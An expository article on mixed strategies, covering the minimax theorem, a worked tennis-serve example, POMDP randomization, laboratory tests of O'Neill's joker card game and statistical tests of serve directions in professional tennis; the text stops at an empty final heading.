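# When Optimal Play Requires Randomness, and How Learned Agents Represent Mixed Strategies

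## Why a fixed choice can lose, and what randomizing secures

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In some of these situations, any fixed habit loses once an opponent has learned it. In the textbook example, matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. One player wins both coins if the faces match, and the other wins both if they differ. Someone who always shows heads, or always shows tails, will lose every round to an observant opponent. A player who shows each face with probability one half, and whose choices the opponent cannot predict, breaks even on average against anyone. Servers in tennis, bluffers in poker and tax inspectors face more complicated versions of the same problem, as do computer programs that learn such games by playing them.

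A pure strategy fixes one action for every situation the player might meet. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one before play. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever faces the players choose, the loser would have done better by choosing the other face. It is also a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

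### The minimax theorem

The central result about two-player zero-sum games is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann presented to a Göttingen seminar in December 1926 and published in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001) follows the reasoning step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Player One uses pure strategy x, player Two uses pure strategy y, and Two pays One the amount g(x, y). If Two discovered x in advance, against the rules, Two would pick the y that makes the payment smallest, so One should pick the x whose smallest payment is as large as possible. This guarantees One at least that amount, which is the floor. The same argument with the roles reversed gives Two a ceiling on what it will have to pay. The floor is never above the ceiling, but it can be well below. In matching pennies, the floor is a loss of one coin for One and the ceiling is a gain of one coin,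 so the bounds don't rule out either outcome.

Von Neumann closed the gap by changing what the players choose. Each now picks a set of probabilities and then draws a pure strategy at random, as if from an urn filled in those proportions. Write ξ for One's probabilities, η for Two's, and h(ξ, η) for the expected payment: every g(x, y), weighted by the chance that x and y come up together, added up. The theorem states that in any such game with finitely many pure strategies

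max over ξ of (min over η of h(ξ, η)) = min over η of (max over ξ of h(ξ, η)).

The floor and ceiling are the same number, which game theorists call the value of the game. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies that secure this value are the ones that make up the Nash equilibria. The guarantee holds even if Two knows One's probabilities exactly, because it depends only on Two not knowing which slip came out of the urn.

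Credit for the idea was later disputed. Émile Borel had written about games of this kind in the early 1920s but had not managed to prove the minimax theorem. Kjeldsen recounts that in 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true initiator of game theory. A more substantive complaint is that minimax play is too defensive. It guarantees the best worst-case result, but against a weak opponent it can win much less than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes.

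The theorem also gives a way to measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows it can gain by playing a best response, measured as the value of the game minus what the strategy then earns. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

### One point of tennis

Tennis offers an example small enough to solve by hand. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, treat each point as a game with two choices a side, a model that Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, had used before them. The server sends the ball to the receiver's left or right. At the same moment the receiver decides, perhaps only half consciously, to guard one side more than the other. The payoff is the server's chance of eventually winning the point, rally and second serve included, and the receiver's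 chance is whatever remains up to 1. Because the two chances always sum to the same total, everything said about zero-sum games carries over. Gauriot and colleagues give these illustrative numbers:

| Server's chance of winning the point | Receiver guards left | Receiver guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

A server who always goes left wins 58 percent of points once the receiver knows it and guards left. One who always goes right wins only 49 percent once the receiver guards right. Without randomizing, the most the server can guarantee is therefore 58 percent. A receiver who always guards left loses 73 percent of points to a server who notices, and one who always guards right loses 79 percent, so the lowest limit a fixed choice can guarantee on the server's win rate is 73 percent. Mixing has to close the gap between 58 and 73 percent.

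Let the server go left with probability p. If the receiver guards left, the server wins 0.58p + 0.73(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.73 − 0.15p. If the receiver guards right, the server wins 0.79p + 0.49(1 − p), or 0.49 + 0.30p. The receiver will pick whichever is lower. As p rises from zero the lower of the two climbs, and past a certain point it falls, so the server's best floor is at the crossing:

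0.73 − 0.15p = 0.49 + 0.30p, which gives p = 0.24/0.45 = 8/15.

At that p both expressions equal 0.65. The receiver's problem works the same way. If the receiver guards left with probability q, the server wins with probability 0.79 − 0.21q when serving left and 0.49 + 0.24q when serving right. These are equal at q = 0.30/0.45 = 2/3, where both are again 0.65. The server can secure a win probability of 0.65 and the receiver can hold the server to it, so 0.65 is the value of the game.

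Always serving left has an exploitability of 0.07, or seven points in every hundred, and always serving right has one of 0.16. The server loses these points only if the receiver adjusts. Against a receiver who keeps guarding left two thirds of the time, a server who always serves left still wins 65 percent of points. Small errors in the mix lower the server's guaranteed win rate only slightly, and a server who tosses a fair coin for every serve still wins at least 64 percent of points on average. Shifting the mix from the optimal 8/15 probability of serving left toward the right lowers the guaranteed win rate by 0.30 per unit of probability, twice the 0.15 per unit lost by shifting it toward the left.

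The server's optimal mix guarantees a win rate but doesn't take advantage of the receiver's mistakes. Suppose the receiver mistakenly guards each side half the time. Serves to the left now win 68.5 percent of the time and serves to the right 61 percent, yet a server who goes left with probability 8/15 still wins exactly 65 percent. Always serving left would win more, but the receiver could exploit that pattern after noticing it.

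Each player's proportions come from the opponent's payoffs. The server goes left with probability 8/15 because that mix makes guarding left and guarding right equally good for the receiver, who then gains nothing by adjusting. Counterintuitively, improving the left serve can lead the server to use it less. Suppose the left serve improves only when the receiver guards right, raising that 0.79 to 0.85. The server then goes left with probability 8/17 (about 0.47, down from 0.53). The receiver now guards left about 71 percent of the time, so part of the server's benefit comes from serves to the right. The value rises slightly, to about 0.66. If the left serve instead improves when the receiver guards left, the server goes left more often, and a large enough improvement ends the mixing altogether. If the 0.58 became 0.75, serving left would be better whatever the receiver did, and the server could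 announce it in advance without losing anything.

### What equilibrium play should look like from outside

An observer of a real match does not know the four numbers in the table, so they cannot compute the right proportions and compare them with a player's record. But the observer can still test two predictions without those numbers.

In equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability must earn the same expected payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove this in *Lecture 14*, their teaching notes on mixed equilibrium. If one action in the mix earned less than another, the player could raise their payoff by shifting probability to the better action, so the mix would not be a best response. A tennis server's win rate should therefore be the same on serves to the left and to the right. The argument also applies to flat serves, slices and kicks, which is why Gauriot and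 colleagues can pool them by direction.

Comparing the server's two win rates tests the receiver's mix, not the server's. The rates are equal when the receiver guards left and right in the correct proportions; against the half-and-half receiver above, they were 68.5 and 61 percent. Even a server with a badly wrong mix would have equal win rates against a receiver who guards left two thirds of the time. The server's mix is correct when guarding left and guarding right are equally successful for the receiver, but this can't be checked from a match record because the record doesn't show which way the receiver was leaning.

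The other prediction is serial independence, meaning that past choices don't help predict the next one. Walker and Wooders base this on their own theorem that, in games scored like tennis, equilibrium consists in playing each point as if it were the only one, regardless of the score or what just happened. They cite Martina Navratilova, who described the plan for the 1990 Wimbledon final in similar terms: "Think about that point and that point only." The prediction assumes that the chances of winning stay the same from one serve to the next. If repeating a serve makes it more accurate, the payoffs depend on history, and even equilibrium play can show a pattern.

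Mixing serves in the right proportions doesn't help if the receiver can predict the sequence. Suppose a server strictly alternates left and right. Half the serves go left, close to the ideal 8/15, but a receiver who has spotted the pattern guards the correct side every time. The server then wins 58 percent of the points served left and 49 percent of those served right, or 53.5 percent overall, which is less than the 58 percent from always serving left.

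### Why an indifferent player would bother

Against a receiver who guards left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent of the time whether she goes left, goes right, mixes the two eight to seven, or chooses by the second hand of a clock. Her own payoff therefore gives her no reason to randomize, let alone in the exact proportions that keep the receiver indifferent. Game theorists have offered several explanations for why she would still do so.

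The oldest reason to randomize, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is concealment. The 8/15 mix earns 0.65 whatever the receiver does, while the alternatives earn it only as long as the receiver fails to react. One objection is that in equilibrium the receiver does not react, so the mix protects against something the theory assumes will not happen. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who deliberately randomize usually want to influence somebody. A tax authority, for example, wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and strongly prefers some rates to others, but committing to a mix that the other side can observe is a different game. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, repair the concealment argument by giving each player a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out the mix. Players with almost any such estimate then strictly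 prefer what they do to the alternatives. Some deliberate randomizing remains whenever the best replies form a cycle, as they do in tennis, where the best reply to serving left is guarding left, the best reply to that is serving right, and so on.

In 1973 John Harsanyi gave another account of mixed equilibria, in which nobody randomizes. Each player has small private reasons for preferring one action on a given occasion, and because the opponent cannot see them, the player's behavior looks random. In the tennis game, suppose that on every point the server has a private leaning toward the left or the right, worth up to one percentage point of winning chance, with all sizes equally likely, and that the receiver has an independent leaning of the same kind about which side to guard. Each player then follows a cutoff rule, going left if that point's leaning toward the left exceeds some threshold.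 When the two thresholds are best responses to each other, the server goes left 54.1 percent of the time and the receiver guards left 66.5 percent of the time. If the leanings are worth at most a tenth of a percentage point, the server goes left 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent in the original mix. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such pure equilibria as the private leanings shrink to zero, a result known as the purification theorem.

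Purification removes the indifference, since players now almost always have a strictly best action. It requires the disturbances to be independent across players, and it becomes harder in games with several moves, where theorists have built examples of mixed equilibria that no small payoff disturbance can reproduce. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend the approach to such games by disturbing each player's payoff at every possible ending. Osborne and Rubinstein are sceptical of a close relative of Harsanyi's idea, in which the private information has no bearing on payoffs. They object that if a manager's pricing depends on what the manager had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium, and that economists who appeal to hidden factors rarely say what the factors are. Harsanyi's version partly avoids these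 objections because the private leanings are real reasons to act, but economists still need to identify them.

A last answer places the probabilities in the opponent's beliefs. The server serves somewhere, and "8/15 left" describes what the receiver believes about the server. In equilibrium, each action to which the opponent gives positive probability must be a best response for the player who might take it. Rubinstein (1991) objected in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the usual account of a "strategy" does not fit the way theorists use the word. The belief interpretation yields only a weak prediction, that the server will choose a best response, and in the tennis game either serve is one.

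Both answers imply the same long-run frequencies, but they differ in whether an observer could predict each serve. If the server tosses a mental coin, an observer who knows the exact mix still cannot be sure of the next serve. But if Harsanyi is right, an observer who could see the server's private leaning could predict every serve correctly.

### Drawing a plan once, or drawing at every decision

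In a mixed strategy, strictly defined, the player randomly picks one complete plan before play and then follows it. Few real players work like that, and a long game has an enormous number of complete plans. The practical alternative is a behavior strategy, which gives action probabilities at each decision point. The player makes a new random choice each time.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the difference between mixed and behavior strategies usually does not matter. In any finite game where a player has perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets earlier moves or anything learned during play, every mixed strategy has a behavior strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, and vice versa. Without perfect recall, this equivalence can fail. For example, a player who moves twice might choose with equal probability between the plans "left, left" and "right, right". A player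 who remembers the first move can imitate this with a behavior strategy by tossing a coin for the first move and then repeating that move. A player who has forgotten the first move can only toss again, and will play "left, right" a quarter of the time, which the original strategy never does.

### When randomness is unnecessary

Many games need no randomness. In chess, both players see the whole position and move in turn, so one can in principle reason backward from the final positions, marking the best move at each point given the best replies to follow. This yields a pure strategy that secures the value of the game even against an opponent who knows it, because it already assumes the best reply at every step. Hidden information can create a need for mixing, as when the opponent moves at the same moment or holds cards the player cannot see. Even then, some games have a pure equilibrium, like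 the tennis point with the overwhelming left serve.

A lone agent that can fully observe its situation does not need randomness either. The standard model of this case is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Every finite problem of this type has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, regardless of what happened earlier.

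This changes when the agent cannot tell some states apart. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R in one state earns −R in the other. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once, then gets −R at every later step. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin at each step averages zero.

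If R is 1 and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the best fixed action totals −8, while an agent that tosses a coin at every step averages 0. An agent that could see the state would total 10. But an agent with just enough memory to alternate its two actions totals at least 8, so in this problem remembering the last move works much better than randomizing. The example also shows that Kuhn's equivalence can fail without perfect recall. An agent that tosses its coin once, at the start, and sticks with the result averages −9, which is worse than the better fixed action and far worse than tossing at every step.

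The best probabilities need not be equal. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state problem in which the agent observes nothing and the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) shows that there is always an optimal memoryless policy with limited randomness. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent loses nothing by acting deterministically on any observation that only one state can produce.

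It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on whether random memoryless policies are generally superior. It also cites a proof that deterministic policies with a long enough finite history come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy of any kind.

Constraints give a lone agent another reason to mix. Suppose a courier earns 10 per trip on a fast route that uses one unit of fuel and 4 on a slow route that uses none, and may use at most half a unit per trip on average. A courier who always takes the same route must take the slow one, and earns 4 per trip. Taking the fast route with probability one half raises the average to 7. No one is trying to outguess the courier, so the choices do not have to be unpredictable, and alternating between the routes would do just as well over many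 trips.

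## Students playing a four-card game in the laboratory

An experimenter who sets the payoffs can calculate the correct mix and compare it with what people do, which nobody can do with a real tennis match. For a long time, people's choices did not match the theory well. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, quote the game theorist Barry O'Neill's recollection that laboratory tests had almost ceased by the mid-1960s because the theory had received so little support. O'Neill's own 1987 experiment seemed to support the theory, and economists have been rerunning and reanalyzing it ever since.

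### The joker game

Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show one card at the same time. Player A wins if both show the joker, or if they show two different number cards. Player B wins if the number cards match, or if exactly one player shows the joker. In O'Neill's experiment, 25 pairs of subjects played 105 rounds each for five cents a round, always against the same opponent, making 5,250 decisions in total.

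To find the equilibrium, suppose B shows the joker with probability j and divides the rest evenly among the number cards. A's joker wins with probability j. A number card from A wins only if B shows one of the other two numbers, which has probability (2/3)(1 − j). A is indifferent when these probabilities are equal, so j = 0.4, and the same reasoning about B's choices gives 0.4 for A's joker. Each player should therefore show the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time, and A then wins 40 percent of the rounds.

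Earlier experimenters had to assume something about how much their subjects valued different sums of money. A round of O'Neill's game can end only in a win or a loss, so anyone who would rather win than lose has the same equilibrium strategy, whatever their attitude to risk.

The pooled results were very close to the theory, which predicts that players will play the joker 40 percent of the time and that player A will win 40 percent of the time. Walker and Wooders later tabulated every player's record, and the averages from their table are 39.4 percent for jokers and 41.0 percent for player A's wins.

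Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the same data and found much less support for the theory. Players' choices were serially correlated, and several players' choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices. Brown and Rosenthal took this dependence on opponents as a sign that the players did not believe they were facing a minimax opponent, since reacting to one gains nothing. They also found no evidence that play moved toward minimax as the players gained experience.

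Someone who drew the joker with probability 0.4 in each of 105 rounds would have about a 96 percent chance of showing it in 30 to 50 percent of them. In the table from Walker and Wooders, 14 of the 50 players fell outside that range, and the extremes were 16 and 72 percent. The player who showed the joker 72 percent of the time was in role B, so an opponent who always showed the joker would have won 72 percent of the rounds. The actual opponent won 83 percent of the rounds in which they showed the joker, but they showed it only a third of the time and won 42 percent of all rounds.

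The results contradicted both testable predictions. Walker and Wooders rejected equal win rates for the joker and the number cards for 10 of the 50 players, when chance would produce two or three. Gauriot and colleagues applied a newer test to the whole group and decisively rejected equal win rates. Fifteen players failed the test for serial independence, 13 of them because they switched between the joker and the number cards too often.

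### How an average can look right when nobody mixes

Suppose 40 percent of the players always showed the joker, and 20 percent always showed each of the number cards. The pooled frequencies would match the optimal mix exactly, yet an observant opponent could beat any of these players in every round. Smaller differences between players can also average out in the pooled data, and in O'Neill's data they largely did.

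Averaging over time can hide as much as averaging over people. A tennis server who strictly alternates left and right, for example, serves to each side half the time without randomizing. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) use the same kind of alternation to distinguish matching the equilibrium on average from randomizing with the equilibrium probabilities. They credit Brown and Rosenthal with first raising the distinction in experimental work. Later experiments have found the same difference. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs played games with three actions per player, and average play was close to equilibrium despite strong cycles.

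A player can miss the equilibrium by choosing the wrong probabilities or by failing to randomize according to the right ones. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, separated these two errors by having subjects in O'Neill's game reveal the mixtures they intended to play. The intended mixtures also differed from minimax, so failure to randomize cannot fully explain why subjects missed the equilibrium.

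Discussing choices with a partner seems to help players choose each option in the right proportion, but not make each choice independent of earlier ones. In *Minimax Play by Teams*, Okano (2008) had 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams play the game on computers, with colors in place of cards because the original cards had drawn people toward the ace. Pooled choice frequencies were within one or two percentage points of the prediction in both groups. Okano rejected equal win rates for 8 of 36 individuals and 3 of 36 teams, and the teams' choice frequencies varied around the equilibrium about as much as random draws would. But the teams' successive choices were no more independent than the individuals', and if anything slightly less so.

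The correlation also differed in direction, with Okano's subjects mostly repeating themselves too often and O'Neill's switching too often, as people usually do when psychologists ask them to produce a random sequence. Okano suspects that playing anonymously on a computer encourages repetition and that flipping cards face to face encourages switching. If that is right, the pattern an opponent could exploit depends on fairly superficial features of the setting.

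By contrast, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, report experimental support for minimax play in two-person zero-sum games. Still, pooled frequencies alone are weak evidence that any player is randomizing.

### Raising a player's own prize

O'Neill's game doesn't show whether people understand where equilibrium probabilities come from. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this more directly in 2001 with a version of matching pennies, one of a set of games that their subjects played only once. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, who gave the same game to AI models, sets out its payoffs. In units of the smallest prize, they are:

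| Row's prize, Column's prize | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

With k = 2 the game is symmetric, and both players should choose each action half the time. Goeree and Holt then raised k to 8 and changed nothing else. Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, so Row's mix doesn't depend on k. Column's mix has to keep Row indifferent, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k, which falls from one half to one eighth.

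Play was fairly close to equilibrium in the symmetric game, but with the larger prize, 96 percent of people in the Row role chose Top. Top looks attractive because it earns 4.5 on average against a Column player who is equally likely to choose Left or Right, while Bottom earns 1.5. But a Column player who expects Top should always play Right. Top then earns Row 1, while Bottom would earn 2.

Random error explains some of the pull toward Top. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λU), where U is the action's expected payoff given how the other side actually plays and λ measures how precisely people respond. When k = 8, this version predicts that Row will favor Top, but if both players have the same λ, the predicted probability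 of Top never exceeds about 85 percent. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, attribute such results to payoff asymmetries combined with noisy introspection about what others will do. In their account, players' beliefs about the opponent can be wrong, which a quantal response equilibrium rules out.

### Learning from wins and losses

When people play the same game many times, there is a simpler account that involves no reasoning about the opponent. A reinforcement learner keeps a score q for each action. After round t, in which the player earns a payoff r(t), the scores change as follows:

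q_j(t + 1) = φ q_j(t) + r(t) if the player chose action j,

q_j(t + 1) = φ q_j(t) if the player chose something else.

The probability of choosing an action in the next round is its share of the total score. Scores don't fade in the basic version, where φ = 1, but a lower value makes the player gradually forget. A player in O'Neill's game might start with a score of 5 on each card and get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win with the joker would then raise the joker's probability from 25 percent to 6/21, or about 29 percent, and a loss would change nothing. With starting scores of 50, the same win would raise it to only 25.4 percent. The size of the starting scores therefore controls the speed of learning, and it is the basic model's only parameter.

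Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, tested this approach on every experiment they could find that had at least 100 rounds and a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies, and on a new one of their own. A model with adjustable parameters will usually fit old data better than a theory with none, so they also simulated each experiment with parameters estimated only from the others. Even the one-parameter model consistently predicted behavior better than equilibrium did. Adding forgetting and some experimentation improved the predictions further, as did using a noisy form of fictitious play, in which players form beliefs from their opponents' past choices and tend to pick the best response to them.

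The basic model leaves out information that players have. After losing a round of O'Neill's game, a player can see which cards would have won, but the rule gives those cards no credit. It also never makes a card less likely just after the player has shown it, so it cannot produce the excessive switching of O'Neill's subjects. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked subjects what they expected their opponents to do. A model built on those stated beliefs predicted changes from one round to the next far better than Erev and Roth's did. Learning over rounds also cannot explain Goeree and Holt's 96 percent, since their subjects played only once.

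Learning doesn't have to lead to equilibrium. Cason and colleagues added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time in both versions. Under fictitious play, a model of learning, players settle near equilibrium in the stable version, but in the unstable one they cycle among rock, paper and scissors and stop using Dumb. The people in the experiment used Dumb less in the unstable version when the stakes were high, as the model predicts, but they never came close to giving it up.

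### Whether footballers do better

Professional athletes in some sports face mixing problems in their work, and their play on the field is closer to equilibrium than students' play in the laboratory. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that this skill carries over to the laboratory. Spanish professional footballers played O'Neill's game in a university laboratory, and their pooled frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent. Individual players also matched the equilibrium mix, and their choices were serially independent.

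Levitt and colleagues could not reproduce this. They recruited students, poker professionals at the 2006 World Series of Poker, and 32 people from three American football clubs, nearly all of them squad players. In O'Neill's game, they could reject the equilibrium mix for roughly 20 to 45 percent of individuals, depending on group and role, compared with 5 percent of the Spanish footballers. In one of the two roles, 63 percent of the American footballers were more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium mix.

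To check whether the professionals were deliberately exploiting weak opponents, Levitt and colleagues had 21 poker players face a computer that began with the equilibrium mix and then exploited any departures from it. The players were told how the computer would play, but they still did not play minimax. Another 13 faced a computer that chose all four cards equally often. They won 57.5 percent of the payoffs, when the best response would have won 62.5 percent, so they noticed some of the weakness but didn't take full advantage of it.

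Levitt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the professionals did not connect the card game with their own work. When 12 of the footballers were asked an open question about similar games, none mentioned penalty kicks. But the two experiments differed in other ways. The Americans played teammates in a locker room, without screens to hide the cards, for 75 rounds in each role, whereas the Spaniards played 200 rounds in one role against players from other teams. Levitt and colleagues say they don't know which of these differences mattered.

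Wooders (2010) raised a more basic problem in *Does Experience Teach?* by showing that the Spanish data are themselves inconsistent with minimax play. The professionals' mixtures changed during the experiment, and their action frequencies were negatively correlated between its two halves. A player who showed a card too often in the first half tended to show it too rarely in the second, which brought the overall frequency close to the target even though the choices were not independent.

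A player's totals can be closer to the correct proportions than random play would usually produce. Over 200 rounds of a two-choice game, roughly one in eight players who drew at random with the correct probabilities would finish more than five percentage points away from them. Levitt and colleagues found no professional that far off in the two-choice game that Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran. The footballers may well have known the right proportions better than students do, but keeping their totals close to those proportions is a different skill from being unpredictable. An opponent who noticed them correcting their totals could exploit the pattern.

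## Serve directions in professional tennis

Tennis lets researchers study experts at the game they play, so it doesn't matter whether their skill carries over to card games. Each match contains hundreds of serves between the same two people, and each point has one winner. Researchers can't observe the payoffs or the receiver's choice, so they test whether servers win equally often with each serve direction and whether the sequence of directions is serially independent.

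### Treating a serve as a simultaneous choice

In the men's matches that Gauriot and colleagues studied, first serves average 160 kilometers per hour and take about 0.45 seconds to reach their first bounce. A receiver who waits to see the ball's direction will often be too late, so receivers have to lean one way, at least mentally, at about the moment the server decides. Watching the server's body helps only a little. Zhu and Naikar (2026) explain in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning* that professionals train to keep the same motion for every direction. The server can see where the receiver stands but not what the receiver expects. Treating the two players' choices as simultaneous works best for the fastest servers and less well for second serves, which are slower.

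Testing for equal win rates also requires many plays of the same game. Servers alternate between the right side of the court, called the deuce court, and the left, called the ad court, and their chances of winning a point may differ between the two. Walker and Wooders therefore treat a match as four "point games", one for each combination of server and court. They assume that within a point game, each pair of choices by the server and receiver always gives the server the same chance of winning the point, so Björn Borg's 99 first serves from the deuce court in the 1980 Wimbledon final count as 99 plays of one game.

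Points in a tennis match can't be exactly identical and independent, since players tire, learn and respond to the score. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) treats tennis as a problem of rationing effort. Points won in a lost game are wasted, so a player who is far behind benefits from saving energy for the next game, and the chance of winning a point then depends on the score. The effect may be modest. Klaassen and Magnus (2001) tested nearly 90,000 Wimbledon points and rejected the assumption of identical, independent points, but they found only small deviations from it, according to *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024).

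### Ten matches on videotape

Walker and Wooders watched recordings of ten matches played between 1974 and 1997, nearly all of them finals of major tournaments. They left out the 6 percent of first serves aimed at the middle, which left 3,026 serves in 40 point games. Servers won 64 percent of the points that began with a first serve to the left and 65 percent of those that began with one to the right.

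They then tested each point game separately at the 5 percent level, at which a test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty. If win rates were equal in all 40 point games, chance should have produced two rejections, and they found one. In that game, Pete Sampras, serving to Andre Agassi from the deuce court at the 1995 US Open, won 61 percent of points when he served left and 85 percent when he served right. When they combined all 40 point games, they found that equal win rates would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 85 percent of the time. For O'Neill's card players, the corresponding figure is about one in 80 trillion.

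A test can fail to reject equal win rates because it is too weak to detect a difference. Mats Wilander, serving from the deuce court at the 1988 Australian Open, won 80 percent of points when he served left and 63 percent when he served right. With only 76 serves, even that gap is not statistically significant. *Minimax Under Pressure* (Depoorter, Jantschgi, Lendl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the win rates for left and right serves differ by at least five percentage points in 29 of the 40 point games.

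Walker and Wooders calculated how often their combined test would detect mistakes in the worked example, where receivers should guard left two thirds of the time. If every receiver guarded left only half the time, the test would reject equal win rates with probability 0.58, rising to 0.98 if they guarded left 40 percent of the time. The test would almost always miss smaller mistakes. Gauriot and colleagues calculate that if receivers guarded left 60 percent of the time, the probability of rejection would be 0.085, compared with 0.05 if they made no mistake. Moderate errors by the receiver are hard to detect in this game because they change each of the server's two win rates by only a percentage point or two.

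Tang, Hsu and Huang, in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, collected a broader set of matches, including women's and junior matches, and found that the data passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. They too suspected that the win-rate test lacked power, and they found that simple rules based on little information outperformed minimax for a significant number of top players. Another possible weakness of Walker and Wooders's study is that they picked long matches to get more data, and a match may be long partly because both players are playing well.

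### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, with 465,262 usable serves from 3,172 matches played between 2005 and 2009. Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments, recorded the serves. They included every match with Hawk-Eye data, not just the long ones, so their thousands of point games had only about 30 first serves each.

The older test is unreliable when there are many point games with few serves in each. For each point game, it produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true win rates are equal. When they are equal, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a small number of serves allows only a limited number of results, so the p-values bunch together at certain values. For example, in 30 coin tosses, the imbalance between heads and tails can take only 16 values,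 so a test of whether the coin is fair has only 16 possible p-values. The bunching is hard to notice with 40 coins but obvious with 7,000. In simulations of 7,000 point games with equal win rates, Gauriot and colleagues found that one version of the older test rejected equality every time and another rejected it 65 percent of the time.

Their replacement begins with Fisher's exact test. Suppose a server hits 15 serves to each side and wins 20 of the 30 points. If direction makes no difference, every way of distributing the 20 wins among the 30 serves is equally likely. The probability that exactly k of the wins came on the left is then

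C(15, k) × C(15, 20 − k) / C(30, 20),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The server's unknown chance of winning a point does not appear in the formula.

Now suppose 12 of the wins came on the left and 8 on the right. The formula gives a probability of 0.877 for 11 or fewer wins on the left and 0.975 for 12 or fewer. Gauriot and colleagues draw a random number between those two values and do the same for every other point game. If win rates are equal, these numbers are spread exactly evenly between 0 and 1, however few serves each point game contains. The researchers can then check whether thousands of the numbers depart from an even spread. A single point game reveals little. In this example, the test narrowly fails to reject equal win rates at the 5 percent level, even though the server won 80 percent of points on one side and 53 percent on the other.

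The test's result depends on random draws, so Gauriot and colleagues run it 10,000 times on the same data and report how often it rejects equality. The test is very sensitive with a sample this large. In simulations where receivers guarded left 65 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent, it rejected equality 85 percent of the time, although the server's two win rates differed by less than one percentage point.

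Men's win rates pass even this test. From the deuce court, male servers won 65.0 percent of points after a first serve to the left and 64.7 percent after one to the right. Across all the point games for men's first serves, the procedure rejected equal win rates in one of the 10,000 repetitions.

The result for women is less clear. They won 57.9 percent of points when serving left from the deuce court and 56.6 percent when serving right, and the procedure rejected equal win rates in 44.7 percent of repetitions for first serves. Because the receiver's mix equalizes the server's win rates, Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's ranking. Women's win rates against the higher-ranked half of receivers were consistent with equilibrium, while those against the lower-ranked half clearly were not. Men's win rates were consistent with equilibrium against both halves.

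Gauriot and colleagues suggest that competition eliminates men who receive badly. Men serve faster than women and hit about twice as many aces, which are serves the receiver can't touch, so a man who guards the wrong side too often may not last at the top level. The evidence about women's rankings is less secure than the evidence about men's. A second test, without random draws, found no significant inequality on first serves against either half of the women. This test is much weaker, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it doesn't support it either.

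The women's departure from equilibrium is small. In the worked example, receivers who guarded left 65.3 percent of the time would produce the same rejection rate. An opponent who fully exploited this would win 65.3 percent of points on serve instead of 65, which would raise her chance of winning a three-set match against an otherwise equal player from 50 to 51.4 percent. Gauriot and colleagues consider even this an overestimate, because a receiver would notice an opponent who always served to the same side.

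### Switching sides too often

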